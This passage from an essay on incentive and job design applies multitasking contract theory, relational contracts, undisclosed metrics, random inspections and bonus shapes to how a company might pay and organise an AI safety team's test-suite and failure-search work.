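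Oguz Erkal and colleagues think the rise probably reflects better reporting, because managers felt less pressure to keep the number down and so workers and supervisors recorded minor injuries they would previously have left out. For this to explain the whole increase, the companies must have been missing at least 23 percent of their recordable injuries before (1 − 1.16/1.51). That is easy to believe given what the carpenters said about their sites. One company in the survey also saw a significant increase in recorded injuries after it stopped tying pay to TRIR, and attributed this to more open reporting. Three companies that had stopped reporting injury rates across the company also described better reporting afterwards.

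The other possibility is that more people were hurt. Most of these companies were turning their attention to serious injuries and deaths, and the multitask model predicts that people will put less effort into preventing minor injuries when the reward shrinks. A company that lets its athletic trainers go might well record more strains. That could be worthwhile if the change in focus prevented deaths, but the analysis reports only TRIR. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an outcome that is hard to hide, such as deaths or hospital admissions. The widening gap fits both explanations, because trust in a new reporting policy builds slowly and the effects of neglected prevention also take time to appear.

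The researchers were less even-handed about the hazard-recognition tool, and interpreted the 0.43 fall in TRIR at the companies that adopted it as a drop in injuries. But if changes in reporting can raise TRIR by 30 percent, they can presumably lower it too. The two analyses covered the same years and used the same survey, so some companies may have made both changes. Oguz Erkal and colleagues say future work should examine the combined effects.

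They also state that they make no causal claims. The companies chose whether to reconsider TRIR, and those that did often also changed other things, including their training and what their leaders talked about. Only some of these companies removed injury rates from pay, so the 0.35 is not an estimate of the effect of ending a bonus.

I still think changes in reporting explain more than changes in injuries do, mainly because so many workers in other surveys admit to not reporting injuries. Either way, a company that plans to drop TRIR from its bonuses should expect its recorded rate to rise and should warn its board and clients beforehand. Otherwise they may see the increase as a failure and bring back the old bonus just as people have started to report honestly.

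## Dividing tasks between jobs and limiting competing work

A bonus for measured work draws people away from unmeasured work only if the same people do both. A company can therefore divide the work differently instead of weakening the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this choice in a model with two identical agents and a large number of small tasks. Each task has its own metric, and the principal can divide the tasks between the agents however she likes.

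### One person for each task

Their first result is that two agents should never be responsible for the same task, because sharing it doubles the risk. As in the earlier case of two metrics, every task in a job must pay the same rate per unit of effort, and that rate depends on the agent's whole workload. Doing only half of a task doesn't lower the rate, so two agents who share a task both bear the full noise in its metric.

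Suppose two people share two tasks, each person needs a bonus of 0.5 on each task they do, and rσ² is 1 for each metric. Each person then bears a risk cost of ½ × 0.5², or 0.125, on each metric, so the total for two people and two metrics is 0.5. If each person takes one whole task instead, they work the same hours and both tasks get the same attention, but the total risk cost falls to 0.25 because each person is paid on only one metric.

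The result assumes that the two people are interchangeable, that each task is small enough to assign entirely to one person, and that the errors in the metrics are unrelated.

### Separate jobs for easy and hard measurement

The cost of risk rises with the square of the bonus. For a metric with rσ² = 1, raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the cost sixteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.32. Noisy metrics therefore belong in the job with the weak bonus and precise ones in the job with the strong bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that even when two agents are identical, the best plan gives one the hard-to-measure tasks, with a weaker bonus and a lighter workload, and gives the other the rest. The company can reward the easily measured job strongly because its holder has no poorly measured task to neglect. If no metric covers the hard-to-measure tasks, the person doing them gets a fixed salary. Holmström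 mentions Neal's proposal to apply this to schools, where some teachers would specialise in social and other soft skills and not be held accountable for narrow test results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory can't make one worker responsible for output and another for quality, because whoever makes the goods can always work faster by taking less care. And if tasks are large, the need to even out workloads may reverse some of their conclusions.

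Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, changed two assumptions and came to the opposite conclusion. In his model, workers do nothing without a bonus, so someone paid a fixed salary for unmeasurable tasks does no work. Each metric also combines two tasks with the wrong weights, and a single bonus can't correct the balance if one person does both. It can then be better to divide the well-measured tasks between two people, because the company can pay each of them a different rate on the same metric.

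The count of hazards fixed is an example. When severe-hazard work was worth three times as much as minor-hazard work, a team paid the same for every hazard achieved 80 percent of the attainable surplus. Suppose instead that one group handles only minor hazards and another only severe ones. The company can keep the combined count as its metric and pay the minor-hazard group 1 per hazard and the severe-hazard group 3. The groups then put in 1 and 3 units of effort, which is the ideal mix.

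The drawback is that noise in the count now affects both groups' pay. In Corts's model, if one of two equally valuable tasks moves the metric twice as much as the other, sharing raises the surplus from 90 to 100 percent of the maximum when workers are indifferent to risk. When they are risk-averse, with rσ² = 1, sharing lowers the surplus from 75 to 65 percent. The hazard arrangement also fails if the severe-hazard group can earn 3 by fixing a loose handrail, so the company has to control which work each group does.

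### Limiting the work that competes

An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Lowering the suite bonus or banning the competing work does the latter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model such rules with an employee who divides her time between the employer's task and private activities that benefit only her. The employer can ban an activity but can't limit how much of it she does. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a limit of 2 percent of the day. If the employer allows an activity, the employee continues until another minute of it is worth no more to her than the bonus she would earn by spending that minute on the employer's task. Her total effort is the same whether or not the activity is banned, so all the time she spends on it comes out of the employer's task. The employer should allow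 the activity if its total value to her exceeds the value of the work it displaces, because she will accept a lower salary in return.

Suppose a day of safety work is worth $1,000 to the company, and t days a week of private consulting are worth 1,500t − 500t² dollars to an engineer.

| Bonus per day of safety work | Days of consulting | Worth to the engineer | Safety work displaced | Best rule |
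|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0.7 | $805 | $700 | Allow |
| $500 | 1.0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| $200 | 1.3 | $1,105 | $1,300 | Ban |
| $0 | 1.5 | $1,125 | $1,500 | Ban |

The consulting is equally valuable in every row, but the engineer does more of it when her bonus is weak because she has little reason to stop. Since a noisy metric calls for a weak bonus, limits on other work matter most where performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret much of bureaucracy as a sensible response to poor measurement. They also show that an employer should ban the activity that workers are most tempted to overdo, even though it may be more valuable than the activities the employer allows. Here the ideal would be half a day of consulting a week, so a ban also loses the value of that half day.

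Some evidence supports this pattern. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits because an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling competitors' products. But Holmstrom and Milgrom can also explain the finding by who owns the customers' goodwill. In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), they argued more generally that strong incentives and freedom from direct controls should occur together.

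For a safety team, the competing work is usually something else the company wants done, and capping the time spent on it may work better than banning it. Google's *Eliminating Toil* describes a cap for the engineers who keep its services running. They aim to spend less than half their time on "toil", repetitive operational work with no lasting value, because it can otherwise fill the whole week. Google averages the figure over several quarters and checks it with surveys. Engineers reported spending about 33 percent of their time on toil on average, but some reported 80 percent, so the average can meet the target even when some people have no time for projects. Google doesn't compare these results with those of teams that lack a cap.

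Restrictions can backfire when outside work gives people a reason to do their main job well. In *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004) studied the English East India Company, which paid its agents in Asia low, flat wages and couldn't monitor them closely because they were more than seven months away by sea. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the company should have banned private trade, but it encouraged the practice. Agents did the company's work partly because dismissal would have ruined their own trade. In survey data on US professors, Casas-Arce and Hejeebu found that those who did more research spent less time on activities such as running their own businesses, but not on activities such as consulting and public speaking, which paid better for active researchers.

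These are correlations, but they suggest that a safety company should be slow to stop its researchers from publishing or giving talks about the failures they find. Researchers who search well build a reputation that makes the work worthwhile, though they may gain more of it by finding surprising failures than dangerous ones.

### Splitting the safety team

The company could divide its safety team into a suite group and a search group. The suite group fixes failures on the test suite and earns a modest bonus for each fix. The search group looks for new failures. Its members earn a fixed salary, and their promotions don't depend on the suite score. An agreed cap limits how much they work on suite fixes and product launches. They need this cap more than the suite group does because they have no bonus to keep them searching.

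Holmstrom and Milgrom's result might suggest giving the suite group a strong bonus, but that group could still game the tests. The company can't make one person responsible for the number of fixes and another for their quality, just as a factory can't divide output and quality between two workers.

The earlier 40-hour team's product was worth √(suite hours × search hours), or 20 on a salary. If the company splits the team in half and gives each group one task, each will happily work 20 hours on it. A suite bonus then doesn't reduce the hours spent searching. If the bonus raises the suite group's work to 25 hours, the value rises to √(25 × 20), or 22.4. The company can also control the amount of searching because it can see how many people it assigns to it, whereas it couldn't see how the old team divided its day.

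That example assumes the tasks are perfect substitutes. If they tire people in partly different ways, someone who alternates will do more in total than a specialist. With C₁₂ = 0.5, the intrinsic benefit from the earlier example and one bonus of 0.5 per fix, two people would do the following amounts of work:

| Arrangement | Suite work | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Both do both tasks, on salary | 1.33 | 1.33 |
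| Both do both tasks, with the bonus | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| One on the suite with the bonus, one searching on salary | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The split protects some of the searching from the bonus, but two generalists on a salary do more searching than either alternative. If searching is worth 2 per unit, their joint surplus is 5.33, compared with 4.25 for the split. The model gives specialists no advantage in skill, and such an advantage could change the ranking. Even so, a company whose staff like to alternate between tasks should try paying everyone a salary before splitting them into specialists.

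### What the split costs

**Lost knowledge.** People who fix known failures learn where a product is weak, which helps them find new failures. If dividing these tasks between jobs makes each hour of searching 20 percent less productive, the value in the 25-hour example falls to √(25 × 16), or 20. The company then gets no more value than it started with, and it also pays a bonus.

Rotating people between the groups would preserve some of this knowledge. Holmström notes that rotation also shows how difficult a task is, because two people have tried it. But a missed failure may surface only after the person who missed it has moved on, and then it is hard to tell whose search was at fault. A small amount of help between the groups, such as an hour a week in each other's meetings, could take up time without passing on much. In the model in *Relational contracting and endogenous formation of teamwork*,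 the best arrangement is either no help between colleagues or a substantial amount.

**Status differences.** For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) ran a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers. They paid everyone in some work units the same daily wage, and paid workers in other units according to their earlier productivity. Where workers couldn't easily observe each other's productivity, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. It also made co-workers less able to cooperate. In an earlier note on the experiment, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2015) concluded that employers need to be open about why pay differs.

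Searching is hard to observe, so a safety team could have the same problem if the suite group earned more. The theory doesn't require this pay gap, because the company can raise the search group's salary β to make up for a weaker bonus. It could set that salary at about what the suite group expects to earn in total, and explain that the bonus reflects what the company can measure, not whose work matters more. The suite group could also become resentful, since it may see its own work as the routine job. Google tells its engineers that they can't build a career on such work.

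Joint work can end up with neither group owning it. For example, someone has to turn each newly discovered failure into a test for the suite. The rule of one owner per task covers only tasks on somebody's list, and both groups can easily leave a handover off their lists. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of accountability for AI, describes how responsibility shared between teams can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for a bad outcome. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment when work extends across several organisations.

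If the suite group's bonus depends on its overall score, the search group should be responsible for this handover, because every difficult new test would lower that score. If the suite group is instead paid a bonus per fix, it can earn more from new tests but would have a reason to prefer easy ones. In either case, the search group should write the tests, and its cap on other work should leave time for this.

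**Weaker informal promises.** Companies often reward good work with promises no court would enforce. Schöttner (2008), in *Relational Contracts, Multitasking, and Job Design*, finds that adding a task to someone's job strengthens such a promise, so broad jobs can be best when the formal metric is badly distorted. Ishihara (2020), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, agrees that splitting tasks between jobs improves the division of effort but makes promises harder to sustain, and finds splitting worthwhile only if the parties care enough about the future. A start-up that may not survive the year therefore has more reason to keep its safety jobs broad than an established company does.

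Product teams create many of the failures that a safety team finds. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that AI engineers interviewed by Widder and Nafus took responsibility only for the components they controlled. A dedicated safety team can make this worse, because a product team with a launch bonus can skip its own checks and let others deal with the consequences. Google similarly warns that if its reliability engineers accept operational work too willingly, developers have an incentive to hand them more, including tasks the developers should do themselves.

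The company can apply the rule of one owner per task here as well. The search group is responsible for finding failures, and each product team remains responsible for fixing those its own changes introduce. The safety team needs the authority to send work back, even when that delays a launch. Otherwise the product team keeps its launch bonus while the search group spends its time on repairs.

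## Using judgement, inspections and undisclosed metrics

The search group in the divided safety team earns a fixed salary because no metric measures how well it searches. A manager who reads its reports may still be able to judge its work well, and the company could base a bonus on her judgement. The company could also inspect some of the work at random. Where it can score several tasks, it could avoid telling the team beforehand which score will count.

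### A bonus that depends on the company's word

Companies use subjective evaluation even when they have plenty of numbers. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes Lincoln Electric, a US maker of welding equipment known for paying piece rates. Its workers earned about half their pay from the number of items they produced and the rest from a year-end bonus, which depended on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. No court can check a rating like that, so the company could call everyone's work poor and keep the money. The bonus is therefore part of what economists call a relational contract, an agreement that works only because each side values the future relationship.

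In a simple version of Baker and colleagues' model, the team's work each year either turns out to be valuable, which is worth 1 to the company, or doesn't. The team's effort t is the probability of a valuable year, and it costs the team 3t². Both sides can see how the year turned out, but neither can prove it in court. The company promises a bonus b after a valuable year. The team expects to gain bt − 3t², so it chooses t = b/6. The company sets the salary so that the job is only just better than the team's alternative, which is worth 0.02 a year. The company's expected yearly profit is then:

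V(b) = t − 3t² − 0.02 = b/6 − b²/12 − 0.02

This is highest when b = 1.

After a valuable year, the company can save b by breaking its promise. The team will then never trust it again, and the company will earn nothing from the relationship. If the company pays, it can expect V(b) every year from next year on. At an interest rate of i (r already stands for risk aversion), that is worth V(b)/i today. The company therefore keeps its word if V(b)/i is at least b:

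**V(b) ≥ ib**

With b = 1, the yearly profit is 0.063. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the team can trust the promise. At 7 percent it is 0.07, and the largest credible bonus is 0.89. At 10 percent no bonus is credible, however small, because a small bonus also brings in little profit. The example makes the company's promise look more credible than it usually would be, because the salary at b = 1 is negative and the team in effect pays for the job. A real employer usually can't charge its staff, so it keeps less of the profit and has less to lose by breaking its promise.

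The relevant interest rate includes the chance that the relationship will end anyway. If the company can borrow at 4 percent and has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, the effective rate is (0.04 + 0.05)/0.95, or 9.5 percent, which is too high to sustain any bonus in this example. High staff turnover matters less, as long as new employees find out how the company treated the people before them. A company that wants its staff to believe in a discretionary bonus could therefore publish how much it has paid out each year.

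### How a metric affects the promise

If the company also has a metric, it can break its promise and fall back on formula pay. It then compares the bonus it would save with the profit that trust adds to the formula:

V(with the promise) − V(formula alone) ≥ ib

In this example, the attainable surplus is 1/12, or 0.083, a year. Suppose the best formula achieves 40 percent of it. Trust can add the other 60 percent, or 0.05 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is just enough to make a bonus of 1 credible, and the company gets the full surplus. Suppose someone then improves the metric so that the formula alone achieves 80 percent. Trust would add at most 0.017 a year, so the company would break any promise, and the team knows this. The company has to rely on the formula alone, so the better metric has reduced the surplus by a fifth.

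A metric can also help make a promised bonus credible, if the metric is too poor to use alone. At an interest rate of 9 percent, no promise in the example is credible by itself. A formula that achieves 20 percent of the surplus brings in 0.017, less than the team's alternative of 0.02. Together, a promised bonus of 0.56 and a formula bonus of 0.09 produce a profit of 0.05 a year. The formula increases the profit that the company would lose by breaking its promise, and it is too weak for the company to use alone afterwards.

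Baker and colleagues interpret Lincoln Electric in this way. Its year-end bonuses came to about twice its after-tax income, which created a strong temptation to withhold them, but the piece rates made its workers so productive that keeping their trust was worth more. They also point to IBM, which gave up lifetime employment in the early 1990s as its prospects worsened and began to reward its business units on measured results. These cases fit the model but don't test it, though they suggest that a safety team should trust a discretionary bonus least when money is short, which is also when managers are most likely to cut maintenance.

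Managers can also use judgement to correct a formula after the event. If hazards at one site were twice as hard to find as usual, a manager who knows this can double the rate per hazard there. The larger the correction, the more the company will be tempted to withhold it. Baker and colleagues recommend fixing part of the rate in the contract, even if that part is sometimes too generous, so that the company has less to withhold.

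### Favouritism and compressed ratings

So far the company has seen exactly how the year turned out, but real supervisors see only some of the work and may care about the person they are rating. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested how both affect ratings in an online experiment with 780 people. Workers typed text from hard-to-read images. Supervisors saw a random sample of each worker's answers and estimated the share the worker had got right. The researchers varied the size of the sample, whether the rating determined the worker's bonus, and whether supervisors were paid for accuracy.

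Supervisors gave higher ratings for the same sample when the worker's bonus depended on them, even though they were rating strangers they would never meet. Those ratings also tended to be less informative about who had done well. Paying supervisors for accuracy made them less generous. The researchers could pay for accuracy because they knew each worker's true score, but a company that knew how well its search group had searched wouldn't need a supervisor's rating.

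Ratings also varied more with performance when supervisors saw a larger sample. A careful supervisor with little evidence should keep her ratings close to the average. Suppose the luck in one sample varies as much as true performance does between workers. If one sample puts a worker 10 points above average, her best estimate is that he is 5 points above average. If four samples each put him 10 points above, her best estimate rises to 8. Compressed ratings can be a sensible response to limited evidence, and ordering supervisors to spread their ratings out would mostly add noise. A manager who sees two reports a year from the search group will rate nearly everyone as average, and a bonus based on those ratings will give the group little reason to work harder.

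Generosity does less harm than compression if a supervisor adds the same amount to every rating. Better work still raises pay by the same amount, and the company can lower salaries to offset the extra pay. Generosity does harm when a supervisor gives more of it to some people than to others. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study of supervisors who had to spread their ratings over a fixed distribution. These supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer, and lower ratings to people further from their own age. Better workers may stay longer, which could explain some of the first result, but the second is harder to explain by performance.

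But supervisors who give high ratings aren't necessarily biased. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* found that teams under high-rating supervisors also did better on objective measures, so some of those supervisors were probably better managers. Kusterer and Sliwka found that supervisors who cared more about other people's earnings spent longer on their ratings and were more accurate, although the researchers had expected them to be more lenient. A company that automatically lowers the ratings given by its most generous supervisors could penalise its best teams.

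Many companies have a committee review the ratings that supervisors propose. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a study by Demeré and colleagues at a large multinational, where such committees tended to reduce leniency. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels and colleagues in which groups of raters were more accurate than one rater. A single rater who had as much information as the group also gave less compressed ratings, so part of the benefit comes from the extra evidence. Baker and colleagues add that it is harder to please several people with different tastes than to please one. Adding raters helps in this way only if their biases are independent. A safety panel of only product managers would probably all prefer findings that don't delay a launch.

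### Keeping the team unsure which metric will count

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service exams should be unpredictable, because students who don't know the questions have to study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when this argument applies to pay.

In their model, the company has a metric for each of two tasks and wants both done. The team finds one task slightly easier, but only the team knows which. The team's cost of effort is ½(t₁ + λt₂)², where t₁ is effort on the easier task, t₂ is effort on the harder one, and λ is how many times harder that task is. If the company pays the same rate for both, the team does only the easier task, however small the difference. Paying more for the harder task would solve this if the company knew which task that was. Letting the team choose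 between two contracts doesn't help, because a premium on one task appeals most to a team that finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent linear contracts can get both kinds of team to do both tasks.

Suppose instead that the company announces a bonus of α per unit on just one task and lets a coin toss decide which, keeping the result secret until the work is done. A team that has done more of the easier task will earn less if the coin picks the other one. Because the team dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth more to it in that case, by a factor of e^(rα(t₁ − t₂)). It keeps adding effort to the harder task until this factor makes up for the extra difficulty:

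e^(rα(t₁ − t₂)) = λ

t₁ − t₂ = ln λ / (rα)

Balancing effort between the two tasks insures the team by making its pay depend less on the coin toss. If the second task is 10 percent harder (λ = 1.1), with r = 4 and α = 1, the team puts 0.24 into the easier task and 0.22 into the harder one. If r is below about 0.2, the team is willing to take the gamble and does only the easier task.

The coin toss makes the team's pay riskier. With a transparent contract, the company could get the same total effort by paying a rate of 0.48 on both metrics. Under the coin toss, it pays a rate of 1 on one of them, which more than doubles the variance that metric noise causes in the team's pay. The coin itself adds very little risk here because the team's efforts are nearly equal.

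Whether the coin toss is worthwhile depends on the noise, σ². Suppose the company's benefit is three-quarters of the smaller effort plus one-quarter of the larger. If σ² is 0.02, the company gets 0.068 from the coin toss and 0.052 from the best transparent menu, by Ederer and colleagues' formulas. If σ² rises to 0.25, the best transparent menu still brings 0.024, but the coin toss is no longer worthwhile.

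In general, Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is most likely to beat a transparent scheme when:

- the team's preference for one task is slight;
- the team strongly dislikes risk;
- the company badly needs both tasks done;
- the metrics are precise, or their errors tend to move together.

If the company already knows which task the team prefers, it does better to openly pay more for the other task. A company may well know this about a safety team, since a manager can often guess that people would rather fix known failures than look for unknown ones.

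Opacity also can't help with a task that nobody can score. It is more useful when scoring is possible but expensive. Suppose the company could hire outside experts to repeat the team's search and count what it missed, but could afford this only every other year. If the team didn't know which years those were, it would have a reason to search every year.

### Choosing before or after seeing the results

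The company could also choose which metric to pay on after seeing the results. Ignoring noise, suppose the team scores 10 on one task and 4 on the other, and each point is worth $1,000. Under the coin toss, the team gets $10,000 or $4,000, and one more point on either task is worth $500 on average. If the company chooses afterwards, it will pay on the lower score because that is cheaper. Another point then earns the team $1,000 on the weaker task and nothing on the stronger one.

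Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009) describe this additional incentive for balance in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, an earlier version of the paper. According to the 2018 version, choosing afterwards produces the same total effort as choosing at random, but the team splits its effort more evenly between the tasks and bears less risk. The company does at least as well as it would with a random choice.

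Choosing afterwards also requires less commitment. With a coin toss, the company has to honour the result even when that means paying on the more expensive score, so someone outside the company should probably hold the sealed result. If the company chooses afterwards, it only has to pay under one of the two announced formulas, and everyone expects it to pick the cheaper one.

The model accounts for the risk in the team's pay but not for any loss of trust. Staff may feel cheated by an employer that always picks the lower figure, even if they agreed to the rule. Baker and colleagues discuss a teaching case about a composite law firm whose pay committee used data such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee didn't say how much each item counted, because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula. The partners came to doubt that the committee knew enough to judge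 them, and its recommendations led to a heated meeting and calls for a review.

The law firm was more secretive than Ederer and colleagues' scheme requires. In their model, the team knows both formulas but not which one will apply. A team that doesn't know the formulas can't tell which tasks it could lose money by neglecting, or check afterwards whether the company kept its word.

### Deterrence with a limited number of inspections

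Inspections let an employer check how someone did the work without waiting for the outcome. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models an agent who can skip a costly safety step. The principal can inspect at random before the outcome is known, and an inspection reveals only whether the agent took that step. The principal doesn't pay the agent if an inspection shows that the agent skipped the step or if harm occurs.

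Let T be the pay at stake, s the cost of the safety step, p the probability of an inspection and h the probability that skipping the step causes harm. An agent who takes the step keeps T − s. One who skips it expects (1 − p)(1 − h)T. The agent therefore takes the step if:

**T[1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)] ≥ s**

Suppose a product team earns a $50,000 bonus for each release. Before the release, it is supposed to search for new failures, which costs it $5,000 of effort. If it skips the search, visible harm follows 1 percent of the time. With no inspections, skipping loses the team only $500 of expected bonus, so it skips. To make the search worthwhile, the chance of inspection, p, has to be at least 9.1 percent, or one release in eleven. If the bonus is $100,000, 4.0 percent is enough.

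Inspections matter most when harm is rare, because pay alone may then never be enough. Fallah and Jordan show that if h is less than s divided by the maximum expected earnings from the agent's work, no linear contract without inspections will get the agent to take the step, even one that gives the agent all the earnings. For pay alone to work in the example, the release would have to be worth at least $500,000.

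Fallah and Jordan assume that an inspection always reveals the truth. If inspectors notice a skipped search only half the time, the company has to inspect 18 percent of releases instead of 9.1 percent. A half-hearted search would be even harder to notice than a skipped one.

Pay and inspections can partly replace each other. Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal should inspect less and pay more. When the safety step becomes more expensive, pay should again rise or stay the same, but the inspection rate can go either way. Suppose the cost of the search doubles to $10,000. With a bonus of $50,000, the company would have to inspect 19 percent of releases. If it raises the bonus to $150,000, it can inspect 5.7 percent, which is fewer than before the cost doubled.

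When inspectors are scarce, it is important not to spread them too thinly. Suppose ten product teams earn the $50,000 bonus, and the company can make one inspection for every two rounds of releases. If it treats all the teams alike, each has a 5 percent chance of an inspection and none searches. If it concentrates on five teams, each of those has a 10 percent chance, which is enough to make them search. Alternatively, the company could raise the bonus to $100,000, so that a 5 percent chance is enough to make all ten search, and lower salaries to recover some of the cost.

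Fallah and Jordan also study agents who are identical except that some cost more to inspect. The principal may stop inspecting many of the expensive ones, so an agent can gain by being hard to inspect. A contract for safety work should therefore require records that an inspector can read quickly, and should treat missing records as a failed inspection.

### Which tasks to monitor most closely

Fallah and Jordan divide a budget between agents, but a company also has to divide it between a single team's tasks. The deterrence condition suggests how to do this. Suppose the team saves $5,000 of effort by skipping its search and $500 by not rerunning the test suite, and would lose a $50,000 bonus if an inspector caught it doing either. Ignoring the chance of visible harm, the company has to check the search 10 percent of the time and the rerun 1 percent of the time. Once the company has decided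 that a task is important enough to require, it should set how often to check it by how much the team saves by skipping it.

These rates are slightly too low to deter the team from skipping both tasks. Two independent checks would catch the team 10.9 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $5,450, while skipping both tasks saves $5,500. The company can close the gap by never checking both tasks in the same round, which raises the chance of catching the team to 11 percent.

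*Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about the cost of analysing performance data. In its model, a company pays to turn raw data into ratings, and finer ratings cost more. The best rating gives more weight to data about the tasks the agent is more tempted to neglect. The paper's example is a cashier who is supposed to scan items and be friendly to customers. In a simulation, more precise scanner data makes the cashier more afraid to neglect scanning and less afraid to be cold to customers. The shop should then spend less on analysing scanner data and more on analysing customer feedback.

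When a safety team's suite score becomes more precise, the company should therefore move its reviewers to the search for new failures. Managers may do the opposite, because a detailed score gives them more to analyse. The simulation covers only one set of assumptions, and a company can't observe temptation directly. It could ask staff anonymously which tasks they drop in a busy week, and use the answers to set its first inspection rates.

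### What the company must observe and promise

| Method | What the company must observe | What it must commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's or panel's judgement | The quality of the work, before the bonus is due | Paying a bonus that no court would enforce |
| Metric chosen at random beforehand | A score for whichever task is chosen | Honouring the choice, even if it is the more expensive one |
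| Metric chosen after the results | A score for each task | Paying under one of the announced formulas |
| Random inspection | Whether the team took a particular step | Inspecting at the promised rate and withholding pay after a failure |

When inspections work, a company is tempted to stop them, because nearly every inspector reports that the team did what it was supposed to and the visits start to look like a waste of money. If the company quietly cancels them, it saves money immediately and loses the deterrent only when the team notices. The company can make its promise to inspect more credible by giving control of the schedule and budget to someone outside the line of management, such as an internal auditor.

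The search group probably needs both inspections and judgement. An inspector can confirm from the logs that the group ran the searches it reported, and a panel can judge whether those searches were good. The panel should review searches that found nothing as well as those that found failures, or the group will learn to look only where failures are easy to find. A careful search that finds nothing is hard to tell from a careless one, so the panel's ratings will probably fall in a narrow range, and the bonus should be modest. Undisclosed metrics are a better fit for the suite group, because it already has scores for several categories of failure, and the company could pick one at random and base the group's bonus on it.

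## Choosing the form and timing of pay

After choosing which metrics and judgements to pay on, a company still has to decide how pay should rise with the result and when to pay it. The earlier formulas assumed a fixed amount per point. Many bonuses instead pay a lump sum for reaching a target, and others rise more slowly at high scores or stop at a cap.

### Why a threshold can reward gambling

Suppose the safety team expects to finish the year with a suite score of 80. Just before the final test, it could retrain the model in an untried way that is equally likely to raise the score to 100 or lower it to 60. This gamble leaves the expected score at 80. The table compares paying $20,000 for a score of 90 or more, paying $200 for every point, and paying $200 a point up to 80 and $50 a point after that.

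| Scheme | Pay at 60 | Pay at 80 | Pay at 100 | Average pay with the gamble | Gain from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Linear | $12,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Flattening | $12,000 | $16,000 | $17,000 | $14,500 | −$1,500 |

Under the threshold scheme, the team has nothing to lose by gambling, and it can do better than a coin toss. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) models an agent who works, sees how the result is turning out, and can then add any gamble that leaves the average unchanged. A team heading for 80 does best with a gamble that gives exactly 90 eight times in nine and zero otherwise, for an expected bonus of about $17,800. The threshold therefore favours plans that usually just reach the target and occasionally fail completely. Barron and colleagues cite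 work on chief executives who expect to miss an earnings target and cut maintenance or research, which improves reported earnings but adds a small risk of a very bad outcome.

The agent gambles wherever a straight line between two points on its utility curve passes above the curve. If v(y) is the agent's utility from the pay at result y, the most it can expect from a starting point of x is:

vᶜ(x) = the highest value of (1 − p)v(y₁) + pv(y₂), where (1 − p)y₁ + py₂ = x

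Here y₁ and y₂ are the two possible results of the gamble, and p is the chance of the second. The company can offer vᶜ directly, which gives the team the same incentive to work and no reason to gamble. In the example, it would pay $222 for each point up to 90 and nothing for points above that. This change leaves the company no worse off if it is indifferent to risk and better off if it dislikes risk.

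If the agent is indifferent to risk and can't be made to pay more than a fixed sum, the company would like to concentrate pay on the best results, because that motivates work cheaply. Barron and colleagues show that the possibility of gambling removes this advantage and makes a linear contract best. For an agent who dislikes risk, the best contract may flatten at high results. If the agent has to give something up to gamble, pay can steepen a little without causing gambling. Barron and colleagues also show that moving sales from one month to another is mathematically equivalent to gambling, so the timing problem described earlier has the same solution. Mirrlees's contract, with its severe penalty below a low cutoff, is also vulnerable, because a team just under the cutoff has a strong incentive to gamble.

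Like Carroll's defence of linear pay, this argument assumes that the result includes everything the principal values. A suite score leaves some of that out, so any bonus that rises with the score, linearly or not, rewards dangerous shortcuts that raise it.

Flattening pay can also discourage sensible risks. If the retraining were equally likely to produce a score of 100 or 70, it would raise the expected score to 85 but lower the team's expected pay under the flattening scheme from $16,000 to $15,500. This problem matters most in research, where many good ideas fail.

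Some companies are moving the other way. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* describes a new scheme at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, that gives extra stock to the strongest performers. Managers will also hold formal discussions with staff who fall below expectations, so employees face consequences if a gamble fails.

### When the company fears a rare, large loss

A company may want pay to flatten even if its staff can't gamble. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, studied an agent who chooses only how hard to work, and a principal who particularly dislikes large losses. Consider two bets:

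- a 25 percent chance of losing $3 million and a 75 percent chance of gaining $1 million;
- a 25 percent chance of gaining $3 million and a 75 percent chance of losing $1 million.

Both have an average of zero and the same variance, but this principal prefers the second. Economists call her downside risk averse. Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter think this describes a hospital patient, a food safety regulator, or a board of directors with a legal duty of care.

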